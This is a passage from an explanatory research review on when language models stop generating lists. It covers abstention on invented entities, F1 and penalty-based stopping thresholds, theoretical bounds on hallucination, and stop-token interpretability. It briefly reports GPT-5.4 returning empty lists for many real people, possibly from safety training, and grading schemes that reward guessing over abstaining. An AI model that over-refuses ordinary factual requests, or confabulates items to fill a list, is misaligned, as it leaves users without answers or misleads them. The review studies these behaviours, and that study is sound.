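The phrasing of the question made a large difference. Six small open-weight models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether something existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The gap was wider for some other models. On invented terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 2.8% of the time on questions about existence and 35.0% on questions about meaning. Asking what a term means presupposes that it has a meaning, much as asking for an artist's works presupposes that the artist made some. One question,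 a small quota prompt, asked for the three entities most similar to the invented one. The models did worse on it than on questions about dates and places.

The percentages don't carry over to the models in BeQu, because they come from single questions rather than open-ended lists, and from models dating from 2025 or earlier. The comparison with real concepts is more useful. Models that abstained often on invented concepts also tended to abstain on rare real ones (a correlation of 0.755), but the link was much weaker for common ones (0.322). A model's response to invented concepts is therefore a fair guide to how it treats rare real ones, where its mistakes are much harder to notice.

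A low rate of invention can also come from general caution. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest hallucination rate of the six small models, 7.3%, but it was also among the models that most often abstained on well-known, real concepts. Abstaining also didn't always prevent invention. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which a model had declined to answer. Of these, 23 went on to make specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of those 23 contained false information.

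Caution may also explain why GPT-5.4 returned empty lists for 32 of the 100 real people in BeQu. It returned no more than 16 empty lists in any of the nine other categories, which included places, plants and works of art. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training taught it to avoid talking about individuals. If so, it stopped prematurely for a reason unrelated to the knowledge boundary.

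The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. GPT-5.4's recall on people was 13.5%, or about 20% for the 68 people it wrote about. That is close to its recall on places and artifacts, so the empty lists could explain most of the gap between people and those categories. But people were also the worst category for DeepSeek and Llama. DeepSeek's precision on people was 28.7%, its lowest in any category, which suggests that many of the people were obscure, so some of GPT-5.4's empty lists may have correctly reflected a lack of knowledge. Asking GPT-5.4 simple questions about the other 32 people would help show whether it could have given facts about them.

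### Questions with three to ten answers

In BeQu, a model can choose which facts to state, and nobody can say exactly how long the list should be. *ListQA* has 9,045 questions with definite answers, which human annotators took from Wikipedia tables. One example is which large stadiums opened in California between 2017 and 2024. The models' prompt specified that every answer had between three and ten items.

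GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 without thinking, at 36.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest with thinking, at 60.7%. Supplying the Wikipedia page that contained the answer raised the scores of all nine tested models by 34 to 65 points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 34.6% to 84.7%. A model can't score that high if its lists regularly end in the wrong place. Strong models are therefore fairly good at ending a list when they can see the items, and most of the failure comes from having to recall them.

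The clearest evidence about list length comes from human checks of the scoring. People graded about 200 of GPT-5.4's lists, which had an average precision of 34.6% and an average recall of 37.2%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 38.5% and 38.3%. Precision and recall are equal when a list has as many items as the correct answer, so these lists were about the right length, with around five items each, even though most of the items were wrong.

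This is very different from BeQu, where GPT-5.4's precision was more than twice its recall. The minimum of three items probably explains part of the difference. A model that could recall only one stadium had to add two more or disobey the prompt, and unlike in BeQu it had no instruction to leave the list empty. Models also have an advantage in BeQu because they can fill a list with easy facts, such as that a house is a house, whereas in *ListQA* the question determines which facts count.

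Some answers leave out true items, and others include false ones. Claude Opus 4.6 named only three of the five Californian stadiums, the minimum list length. Qwen 3.5 122B listed seven Academy Awards for *All Quiet on the Western Front*, which won four. The first two it listed, Best Picture and Best Director, were wrong, so cutting the list short would have removed mostly true items. Qwen's lists were generally too long. In the graded sample, they had about seven items and a precision of 15.5%.

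The models typically scored only one to three points lower on questions with four or more answers than on questions with exactly three. Weaker models tended to produce more tokens but score lower. Token counts include commentary and extra details, so they are only indirect evidence of longer lists.

Some lists had only one or two items, despite the stated minimum. With thinking off, this happened in 14.0% of GPT-5.4 mini's answers and 29.0% of Gemma 4 31B's. Thinking nearly eliminated such lists for four Qwen models, but it only reduced the figure to 11.8% for Gemma and raised it to 21.7% for GPT-5.4 mini. A model that gave a short list might have stopped too early, or it might have given only what it was sure of. *ListQA* doesn't report how accurate the short lists were, so its results can't distinguish the two. Its scoring also doesn't reward abstention, since a refusal and a completely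 invented list both get an F1 of zero.

Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) found the more cautious pattern in *SciHorizon-Gene*, which tested 27 models on human gene questions with several correct answers. The questions covered related proteins, alternative gene names and where genes are active. Precision was almost always higher than recall. The researchers infer that the models gave only the answers they were most confident about, though the study did not measure confidence. The questions appear to have been multiple choice. If so, the models selected too few options, which is weak evidence about when a model ends a list it has to write itself.

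### The older models that never stopped

The Pythia models described earlier never declined to answer a question about an invented person, while GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 78 of 100 invented subjects. Much of this difference comes from the test conditions. BeQu explicitly allowed models to return nothing and hinted that some lists should be short, whereas the Pythia models had to meet a quota and had no stop token to end a list.

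Instruction tuning also seems to have changed when models stop listing items. *ListQA* compares three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. After tuning, the share of lists with fewer than three items rose from 3.6% to 29.0% for Gemma 4 31B, from 10.2% to 20.2% for Qwen 3.5 35B, and from 6.3% to 11.0% for Qwen 3.5 9B. Tuning may not account for the whole increase, because the base models had seen five example answers, all with at least three items, and may have copied their length. F1 scores still rose for all three models, with Gemma's going from 9.1% to 16.0%.

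Models that usually stop after a few dozen facts still, on rare occasions, produce extremely long lists. In BeQu, Qwen 3.5 27B produced as many as 2,100 facts about a single subject, and DeepSeek V3.2 once gave 9,247 in response to the LMCRAWL prompt. Saeed and Razniewski also report that DeepSeek got stuck in a repetitive loop while writing about ancient Babylon.

A model can stop earlier without stopping in the right place, as the older test of Llama 3 70B showed. A model that stopped in the right place would write less about subjects it knows less about, so its precision would not fall as the subjects became more obscure. Giordano and Razniewski compared popular and obscure subjects, measuring popularity by the number of statements on Wikidata, a public database. GPT-5.4's precision was 62.2% on the most popular subjects and 69.0% on the least popular, while DeepSeek's fell from 48.0%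 to 37.4%. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to adjust how much it says to how much it knows, at least from one subject to another. It may have been following the prompt's advice to give fewer facts about less popular subjects, but DeepSeek had the same advice and its precision still fell.

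## What probability theory says about when to stop

When the later items in a list are uncertain, the best place to stop depends on the penalty for a false item relative to the reward for a true one. Every scoring rule sets that penalty, sometimes at zero.

Suppose a question has five true answers, and a model can offer seven items in turn, with calibrated probabilities of being true of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The table shows the expected results as the list grows. Its last column shows the expected score when each true item adds one point and each false item subtracts three.

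| Items given | Probability of the latest | True items | False items | F1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.85 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 2.65 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 3.65 | 1.35 | 0.73 | −0.40 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 3.85 | 2.15 | 0.70 | −2.60 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 3.95 | 3.05 | 0.66 | −5.20 |

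If the score counts only true items, the model should never stop. The seventh item adds 0.10 to the expected score, and an eighth with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true would still raise it. But a list of seven would contain 3.05 false items on average.

With a penalty of 3 for each false item, an item with probability p of being true adds p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, to the expected score. This is positive only if p is above 0.75, so the model should stop after three items. The expected number of false items among those three is 0.35.

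F1 takes a little more work. If k is the number of items given and S is the number of them expected to be true, then with five true answers the formula for F1 simplifies to:

expected F1 = 2S / (k + 5)

Adding an item with probability p changes this to 2(S + p) / (k + 6). The new value is higher exactly when p exceeds S / (k + 5), which is half the list's current F1. After four items, half the F1 is 0.36, so the fifth item, at 0.40, is worth adding. After five, it is 0.365, so the sixth item, at 0.20, is not. The list should therefore stop at five items, with 1.35 of them expected to be false.

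The rule is exact here because the number of true answers is known, and only approximate when the model also has to estimate that number. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a general version for software that attaches labels to documents. If the probabilities are calibrated, the best threshold is half the highest F1 the software can achieve. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold can't exceed 0.5, so it never excludes an item that is more likely true than false.

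The threshold also falls when the achievable F1 falls, so F1 penalizes guessing least when a model has the least information. Lipton and colleagues show that if every candidate is equally likely to be true, including them all gives the best expected F1. If exactly two of 20 candidates were true and all 20 looked equally likely, the best list by F1 would contain all 20, including the 18 false ones.

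GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 36.5% on *ListQA* without thinking. If we take that average as a rough guide, a calibrated model with that score should keep adding items until their chance of being true falls to about 18%. So the many false items in GPT-5.4's lists are not evidence that it stopped too late, judged by F1.

F1 also varies by no more than 0.03 near its peak, between four, five and six items in the table, so it is an imprecise guide to exactly where to stop.

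### Grading that rewards guessing

Grading single questions as right or wrong creates the same incentive as counting only true items. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the right answer.

They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer containing hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made the case again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that none of the four benchmarks it examined gave credit for abstaining. It also points out that guessing on multiple-choice questions raises the expected score even for a model that knows nothing,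 whereas on open questions the model needs at least some idea of the answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns one and "I don't know" earns zero. Answering then has a positive expected score exactly when the model's probability of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50% and 9 points for a target of 90%. For 75%, the 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. Some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties of this kind.

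In the worked example, a target of 50% ends the list after four items, 75% after three and 90% after one, even though the model's knowledge is the same in each case. (At the 90% target, including the second item, at exactly 0.90, would break even.) Kalai and colleagues argue that the target therefore has to be explicit. One model can adjust to all the penalties if the target is stated, but if it is hidden, a cautious model can be best under one penalty and a bold model under another.

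Such a model would need accurate estimates of its own probabilities, but the instruction to list only "facts you are sure of" made most of the models Ivgi and colleagues tested confabulate more. Including the penalty in training raises other problems. *KARL* (2026) reports that right-or-wrong rewards eliminated abstention, while fixed rewards for right, wrong and abstaining could make a model abstain far too much.

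The proposal also needs adapting for lists. Kalai and colleagues' framework can treat an open-ended answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they say it would be natural to consider degrees of error. Under the all-or-nothing version, a list of one item in the worked example is wrong 5% of the time. A list of three is wrong about 32% of the time if the items are independent, and scores no higher than the one-item list when it is right, so the best non-empty list would always have one item. Scoring each item separately avoids this problem.

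### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would make errors even if its training text contained none, because producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. The way models' answers are graded can explain why later training doesn't stop them from guessing.

The proof starts with a test of telling valid statements from errors. Half the test items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. The proof uses a language model as the classifier by labeling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors.

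Every mistake on this test has a counterpart in what the model writes. An error labelled valid has a probability above 1/E, so the model will sometimes write it. A valid statement labelled an error has a probability of 1/E or less. If such statements make up a large share of real text, a model that matches the text must put a similar share of its total probability below the threshold. The valid statements there can hold very little of it, so the rest must fall on errors. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives:

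error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how much the model's total probability above the threshold differs from the true total. For birthdays, V/E is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a person's birthday never appeared in training and follows no pattern, no classifier can recognise it, so the bound on writing errors is high.

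The number of errors to expect depends on how much the training text leaves out. Alan Turing devised a simple way to estimate how much is missing, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose 20 documents each give one birthday. Einstein's is in eight of them, Marie Curie's in five and Darwin's in three, and four less famous people have one document each. The Good–Turing method uses the share of documents whose fact appears exactly once to estimate the chance that the next document gives a new birthday. Here that share is 4/20, or 20%.

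To see why, suppose we remove one of the 20 documents at random. There is a 4/20 chance that its birthday doesn't appear in the other 19, so the chance that the next document contains a new birthday is also about 4/20. The estimate is very rough with 20 documents, but its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of documents.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this estimate into a lower bound. If 20% of real statements of some kind concern facts missing from the training text, a model that matches the text will also devote about 20% of its statements to facts it hasn't seen. It can't tell which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. The full bound is:

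hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − (two correction terms)

The corrections are small if the training set is large and false statements greatly outnumber true ones. Kalai and Vempala assume that the documents are independent, contain no errors and hold at most one such fact each. They also assume that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others, and their model writes without a prompt. The 2025 paper allows prompts, lets the model say "I don't know", and reaches nearly the same bound. It also describes a calibrated method whose error rate is barely higher than the share of facts seen once, so under these assumptions the bound can't be much improved.

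The bound applies to facts like what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. Publications usually appear many times in training text, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to invent references, and they suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause. Many list questions are closer to the case of publications. The colours of the Olympic rings appear on many web pages, so this theory doesn't predict that a model will add a false sixth colour. It is more relevant to a list of an obscure artist's works.

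### Whether the errors are inevitable

A model can escape these bounds by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. Their summary for OpenAI therefore lists "hallucinations are inevitable" as a common misconception. When a model is writing a list, it can abstain by ending the list, for example by stopping after the fifth colour instead of naming a sixth.

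A model that keeps saying "I don't know" breaks the calibration assumption in these proofs, which requires a model to produce statements about as often as they occur in real text. Its confidence in each item can still match how often it is right, which is the kind of calibration that matters for stopping. The bound therefore doesn't force a trade-off between accurate confidence and accurate lists.

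Another argument that hallucinations are inevitable comes from the theory of computation. In 2024, Xu and colleagues proved that for some sets of correct answers, any language model must be wrong on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this but reply that infinitely many inputs can still be very rare. If someone picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4 and so on, the infinitely many numbers above 20 together come up less than once in a million picks on average.

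A proof shows that some training method can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, given enough correct training examples drawn from the same distribution as users' questions. The proof uses a deliberately crude program called the Rote Memorizer, which stores the training answers and returns blank text for any question it hasn't seen. With enough data, unseen questions become so rare that the blanks hardly matter.

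The amount of data needed can be enormous because it grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With an alphabet of 27 characters, there are about 206 trillion possible inputs of ten characters. Suzuki and colleagues don't offer this as a practical method. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble, the cause is the data or the algorithm rather than a law of computation.

This result is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's. As the training data come to cover nearly everything that might come up, the share of facts seen only once shrinks, and so does Kalai and Vempala's bound. An unusual list question still asks about things the data haven't covered. Suzuki and colleagues put Kalai and Vempala's work outside their scope, describing it as a case where training data and the real world have different distributions. But Kalai and Vempala draw the training documents from the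 same distribution that the model is supposed to match, and facts are missing only because the sample is finite.

### How many items a model could still produce

Researchers can apply the same statistics to a model's output. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked nine models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems and 3,000 times for 50 human diseases. They checked the names against outside sources such as Wikipedia and a disease database, merged different names for the same thing and counted how often each item appeared. They then used the rare items to estimate how many new items would appear if they kept asking.

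Items that appeared only once or twice were nearly missed, so many others probably were missed. Suppose 12 items have appeared once, 5 twice and 2 three times. The basic estimate is that an equal number of further queries would produce 12 − 5 + 2 = 9 new items. Li and colleagues used a smoothed version, which limits the weights on these counts and so allows longer extrapolation.

GPT-4o produced 702 distinct theorems and the older GPT-3.5 produced 868, but the estimated totals were 1,189 for GPT-4o and 1,064 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o's sample had more rare theorems relative to common ones. The number of theorems a model has listed so far can therefore be a misleading measure of its knowledge, since a model that keeps repeating the Pythagorean theorem may still be able to produce many others.

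The exact totals are less reliable. Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of their data, and its predictions were close to the truth when it extrapolated to at most three times as many further queries as had been observed. The published totals extrapolate to 100 times as many. At 100 times, with the smoothing setting that suited most models, the formula subtracts about 26 from the estimate for every item seen twice and adds about 52 for every item seen three times, so small chance variations in the counts can change the estimate a lot.

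Some of the results contradict each other. DeepSeek-V3's estimated total was 241 for theorems alone but 203 for a broader category that included theorems. Gemini 1.5 Flash's estimates for mathematics and Mistral 7B's for diseases have the same problem. Li and colleagues say that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, but only 14 of their 36 figures for theorems and diseases fall in that range, and 21 are higher.

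Even a perfect estimate of this kind would count what a model can say, whether or not it is true, because the formula uses only how often each item recurs. An outside check has to remove the false items first. Without that check, a model that kept inventing new theorems would appear to have a vast store of them. Li and colleagues use the method without such a check to measure the variety of answers to open-ended requests, such as describing a dream job, where the answers don't need to be true.

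The estimate also depends on how the tester queries the model. Clearer instructions, longer lists and a higher temperature all raised the estimated total, though none of them changes what the model has learned. As a guide to when to stop, the method could show that repeated queries would probably produce more valid items, but it can't show whether the next item in a particular list is one of them.

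### Valid output and complete output

Another branch of theory studies the conflict between precision and recall without using probabilities. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an opponent and a generator. The opponent secretly chooses a language, here meaning any infinite set of strings, from a numbered list of candidates, then reveals its members one by one. After each one, the generator has to produce a new string that also belongs to the language. Nobody tells the generator whether it was right. It wins if it makes only a finite number of mistakes.

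Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one method wins for every such list of candidates. This was surprising because Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that no method can always work out which language the opponent chose. The generator can win without identifying the language. Suppose the candidates are all whole numbers, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 4 and so on, and the opponent has revealed 4, 8 and 12. The generator can safely answer 16, because it belongs to every candidate that contains those three numbers.

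If the language is all whole numbers, a generator that produces only multiples of 4 is always right but misses three quarters of the language. In this simple case, the opponent must eventually reveal an odd number, which identifies the language. In harder cases, the generator may have to keep narrowing its output forever to stay valid. As *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) explains, winning the game rules out hallucination in the long run but not mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow range of valid outputs.

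Later papers examined how much completeness a generator has to give up. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proved that a generator can't produce the whole of a language it can't identify. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) concluded that the conflict is inherent under every formal definition of breadth considered until then. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) measured the share of the language that the generator covers and found a less severe result. Their method always covers a positive share, whereas earlier methods could cover a share of zero. Their later work guarantees at least half if the opponent eventually reveals everything.

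All of these generators must eventually stop making mistakes. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) restates the problem in terms of precision and recall, and allows mistakes to continue forever if they become rare enough. A generator that is wrong only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes 9 mistakes in its first thousand outputs and 19 in its first million, so its precision approaches 100%. Allowing such mistakes can raise recall when the opponent never reveals much of the language. In the most extreme case, guaranteed recall rises from near 0% to near 100%.

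But accepting more errors doesn't always improve coverage. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a collection of languages for which no amount of hallucination does. In practice, too, Qwen 3.5 27B's long lists covered less than Gemini 3.1 Pro's short ones. Researchers are still studying how broadly a generator can cover a given collection while staying valid, most recently in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026).

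None of these theorems gives a stopping point. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that every language is infinite, because a generator would otherwise run out of new strings. A list of the Olympic colours does run out, after the fifth. The theory therefore fits requests with endless possible answers, such as a request for true statements about arithmetic, better than it fits finite lists.

### Items that depend on one another

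The worked example used each item's probability separately. This worked because the number of true answers was fixed at five, so the expected F1 depended only on the sum of the probabilities. When the number of true answers is uncertain, the separate probabilities are no longer enough to calculate the expected F1.

*On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers* (Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with four candidates, whose probabilities of being true are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. In the first version, exactly one candidate is true, and the list with the highest expected F1 contains only the first. In the second, there is a 50% chance that none is true, and otherwise the first is true along with one of the others. Each candidate's probability is unchanged, but the best list is now empty, because an empty list scores 1 when there are no true answers. Its expected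 F1 is 0.50, compared with 0.33 for a list containing only the first candidate.

The second version resembles a question about an artist who may not exist. If Haru Tanemura is invented, every manga in the list is false, however plausible its title. As the number of candidates grows, the F1 lost by treating items as independent approaches 1 in the worst case, which is the largest possible loss. The best list can also leave out the item most likely to be true. Waegeman and colleagues construct a case where one item has a probability of 0.39 and another 0.40, and the best list contains only the first. Whenever the second is true, several others are too, so a list with only that item gets a low F1.

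The exact method for finding the best list needs the probability that no candidate is true. It also needs, for each candidate and each possible number of true answers, the probability that the candidate is true and exactly that many answers are true. For 20 candidates, that is 401 numbers. A language model would need some equivalent of this information, including an estimate of how many true answers there are, to choose the best stopping point for F1.

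Dependence also weakens the estimates based on facts seen once. Kalai and Vempala allow one fact per document, but a single web page may list 40 films. If that page appears once in the training text, one observation can create 40 facts seen once, which makes the Good–Turing estimate less reliable than the count suggests. One fact can also be evidence for another. A model that has seen who directed the first and third films of a trilogy may correctly infer who directed the second, and the bound would then overstate the model's errors because it assumes that unseen facts follow no pattern. Li and colleagues treat the 20 theorems in one answer as 20 separate observations, although a model that has just named a theorem will usually avoid repeating it.

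A fixed penalty for each false item works better than F1 when the items are dependent. The expected score of a list is the sum of the expected scores of its items, however they are related, so the 75% threshold in the worked example would still be correct. But the assumption that probabilities fall steadily down the list can fail. The list of halogens described earlier began with two wrong elements, followed by three right ones. A model with low confidence in the first two should have skipped them and continued, because stopping at the first doubtful item would have returned an empty list.

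## How a model produces the next item and the stop signal

Every rule for stopping a list starts from the probabilities of the possible next items. A model computes probabilities from scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. If a line break has a probability of 0.7 and the stop token has a probability of 0.3, the line break's logit is about 0.85 higher.

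Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a long row of numbers and revise it in a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens through many separate units called heads, each of which can pick out different information. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part then processes each token on its own and contributes much of the model's factual recall. Both parts add their output to the row of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers for the latest token into logits.

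### Recalling every answer, then suppressing the old ones

A model that has listed Beijing and Shanghai could find a third Chinese city in two ways. It could check which cities it has given and recall only a new one, or it could recall all of them again and cancel the ones already given. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found evidence for recalling and then cancelling in two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They asked for three cities, songs or films and kept only the lists in which all three answers were correct:

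| Subject of the list | Subjects tested | Llama lists kept | Mistral lists kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 122 | 116 |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 261 | 206 |
| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 1,285 | 965 |

The basic tool was early decoding, which converts the output of a single attention or MLP part into logits, as if that output came at the end of the model. A positive logit means the part promotes a token, and a negative logit means the part suppresses it. In the middle layers, attention mainly carried the subject, such as "China", to the position where the next answer would begin. From the middle layers onwards, the MLPs promoted all three answers, including those already in the list. From about layer 28 of 32, attention gave negative logits to the earlier answers and the MLPs also lowered those answers' logits, so the new answer ranked highest.

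Early decoding shows what a part of the model outputs, but not whether the answer depends on it, so Yan and Jia used causal tracing. They disrupted the prediction by adding noise to the subject or the earlier answers, then restored the original activity in selected parts of the model and measured how far the answer's probability recovered. The recovery peaked at around 0.55 in both cases, so the model relied heavily on the earlier answers as well as the subject.

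Yan and Jia used two more methods to separate what each token contributed. With Token Lens, they decoded only the attention output that comes from chosen tokens, and found that attention to an earlier answer suppresses that answer. With attention knockout, they cut the link from the latest position to chosen tokens and compared the MLP outputs before and after. They found that the MLPs strengthen the suppression but also use earlier answers to promote new ones, so having "Beijing" in the list helps the model produce "Guangzhou". A false item might help produce more false items in the same way, though they didn't test this.

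They also suggest that recall and suppression may not be independent, because attention heads that often promoted a tracked word also tended to suppress one. That evidence is fairly weak. A head counted as promoting or suppressing if its output was unusually high or low for its layer, so a head with large outputs could easily qualify as both.

### After the known answers

Every list in these experiments had three items, so the models never had to continue until their knowledge ran out. Yan and Jia also discarded at least 85% of the song and film lists, and any confabulated items would have been in those discarded lists (although strict matching also rejected some correct titles). They used one prompt wording per model and dataset, and they leave hallucinated answers to future work.

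Yan and Jia say the MLPs promote "all possible answers", but they tracked only the subject and the three answers the model went on to give. Their results don't show whether the MLPs also promoted a fourth correct city or a plausible but incorrect one.

Still, the mechanism suggests how a false item could become the most likely next item. This is an inference, and no one has observed it happening. Suppose that, before suppression, each of the five Olympic ring colours has a logit of 12, white has 7, purple 6 and orange 5.5, and no other token matters. White then has a probability of about 0.1%. If the model has already listed the five colours and suppression lowers their logits to 4 each, white rises to 54%, even though its own logit hasn't changed and the model has gained no evidence for it.

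If the model then suppresses white, purple and orange by the same amount, the five true colours have the highest logits again and the list starts to repeat. The example reproduces the order Ivgi and colleagues observed, with true items first, then false ones, then repeats. Different starting logits would give a different order, so a real test would have to decode a model's layers while it wrote the sixth colour.

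Research on a simpler task fits this account. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined sentences in which one name is repeated but the correct next word is a different name. In models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, copying developed earlier in training than the heads that suppress the repeated name. This might help explain why the early copies of Pythia mostly repeated themselves, but nobody has looked for these heads in the list experiments.

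### What the stop token responds to

Suppression affects which colour follows the numeral 6. By then the list has already continued, because the stop token lost to the line break one step earlier. Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, gives a simple measure of that contest:

stop margin = logit of the stop token − highest logit of any other token

Greedy decoding ends the output as soon as the margin is above zero. In principle, the margin could depend on the length of the output, the number of items still required, or whether anything is left to say.

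*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* trained small recurrent networks (an older design that reads one token at a time) on strings of nested brackets. Some networks learned to predict a stop token, and others never saw one. On strings about ten times longer than those in training, the networks trained to stop scored 0.60 to 0.68 at closing brackets correctly, while the others scored 0.86 to 0.98. Learning to stop had tied the networks' internal states to the string lengths used in training.

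A string of brackets can end only when every bracket is closed. Newman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise such points from a network's internal state. It was at least 90% accurate on the long strings, even for networks that had never seen a stop token, so those networks had usable information about completeness without being trained to stop. But the training strings were all long, which made length an unusually good cue.

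Dräger's networks instead learned to count down. They had to copy eight symbols two, three or four times and then stop, and their internal states came to encode how many tokens remained. When Dräger shifted that state to match one fewer remaining copy, the networks stopped a copy early and reproduced the shortened output perfectly in 94.4% of new sequences, so the countdown controlled the stop token. A quota prompt, such as a request for 25 items, also supplies a number to count down from. A model that used it this way would stop at item 25 whether or not the items were true.

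### Stopping when nothing is left

The closest study of how a list ends uses items the model can see. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave a strip of six panels to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. Each panel held a letter inside a shape, and the model had to list, for example, the letters inside hearts. They then used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of the model into another.

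Researchers first copied activity from one run into another to find out how the model keeps its place. In the first run, the model had listed letters from panels 2 and 4. In the second, it had listed nothing, and the matching shapes were in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. When the copied activity came from layers 13–18, the model usually skipped two matches in the second run and answered from panel 3, as if it had received a count of the letters already listed. When the activity came from layer 20, it answered from panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. By that layer, the model had recorded a position in the image, marking everything up to panel 4 as done.

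After each letter, the model either wrote a comma or ended its turn. Patching 64 of its 1,152 attention heads made a finished list continue every time and an unfinished list stop in 96.8% of cases. Patching 64 random heads had almost no effect. This is direct evidence that a signal about the remaining items can control when the model stops.

Making a finished list continue was easier than making an unfinished list stop. When Gandikota and colleagues cut later tokens off from the word naming the requested shape, finished lists continued in 99.8% of cases. None of the cuts they tried made an unfinished list stop. Continuing may therefore be the default, and stopping may require positive evidence that the list is complete. Another possible explanation is that a model without access to the requested shape continues because there are other panels it could list.

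On longer strips, with seven matches among ten panels, the model never stopped early. It skipped a matching panel in 3.2% of its answers, chose a wrong shape in 1.3% and repeated a letter in 0.1%. But an image displays all the items at once, so the model can compare its list with the panels, whereas a model listing an artist's songs from memory has no such display. It may have internal signals of whether it recognises the artist, but recognising a name is different from registering that no songs are left.

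Experiments with image descriptions also suggest that models respond to what is left to say. Yue and colleagues altered the input to LLaVA-1.5 but kept its description the same length, so length alone can't explain the changes they found in the probability of stopping. The probability rose when they added noise to the image, which left less to describe. It fell when they attached a second image or hid the first 30 tokens of the description.

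Training can still move the stopping point away from what a model is able to say. The models in *The Devil is in the EOS* had learned from short captions and wrote about ten words per image. Further training that only lowered the probability of the stop token produced these changes:

| Model | Words per caption | Reference objects mentioned | False share of objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 OPT | 12 → 34 | 48.6% → 60.8% | 2.5% → 6.2% |
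| BLIP-2 T5 | 10 → 44 | 43.8% → 60.8% | 2.4% → 7.3% |
| PaliGemma | 10 → 23 | 54.9% → 57.9% | 3.8% → 4.3% |

(The word counts come from a different set of images.) The models had been stopping before they described everything they could detect. Their longer captions also contained more errors, although the scoring exaggerates these because it counts any mentioned object as false if the short reference captions omit it. Blocking the stop token without further training often produced incoherent strings of short captions.

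Two studies directly measured the stop token's probability around the end of a reference text. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) found that, in models writing medical reports, this probability peaked at the right place if training had included the stop token, but was low there otherwise. Giving the stop token extra weight in training reduced overlong reports but could make others end too early. *TD-DPO* (2026) found that preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, made the model less likely to stop after the reference answer had ended than a model trained only to imitate good answers.

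A reference text ends where its writer stopped, which needn't be where the model's knowledge runs out. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the stop token's probability after each item of a list recalled from memory. Recording the stop margin after each item, along with whether the item is true, would show whether the margin rises after the last true item. The margin might rise there but stay below zero, which would mean the model has a useful signal too weak to end the list.

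### Losing track of very long lists

Even a model that knows plenty of true items can start repeating itself if the list is long enough. Sileo (2024), in *Attention Overflow*, gave six models a shuffled set of numbers with one missing and asked for the missing number. Most, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were fairly accurate with fewer than 128 numbers. Beyond 256, all six became less accurate and much more likely to suggest a number already in the prompt. Sileo says the problem starts at around 100 items. Repetition also grew when the prompt listed films a user had seen and asked for another.

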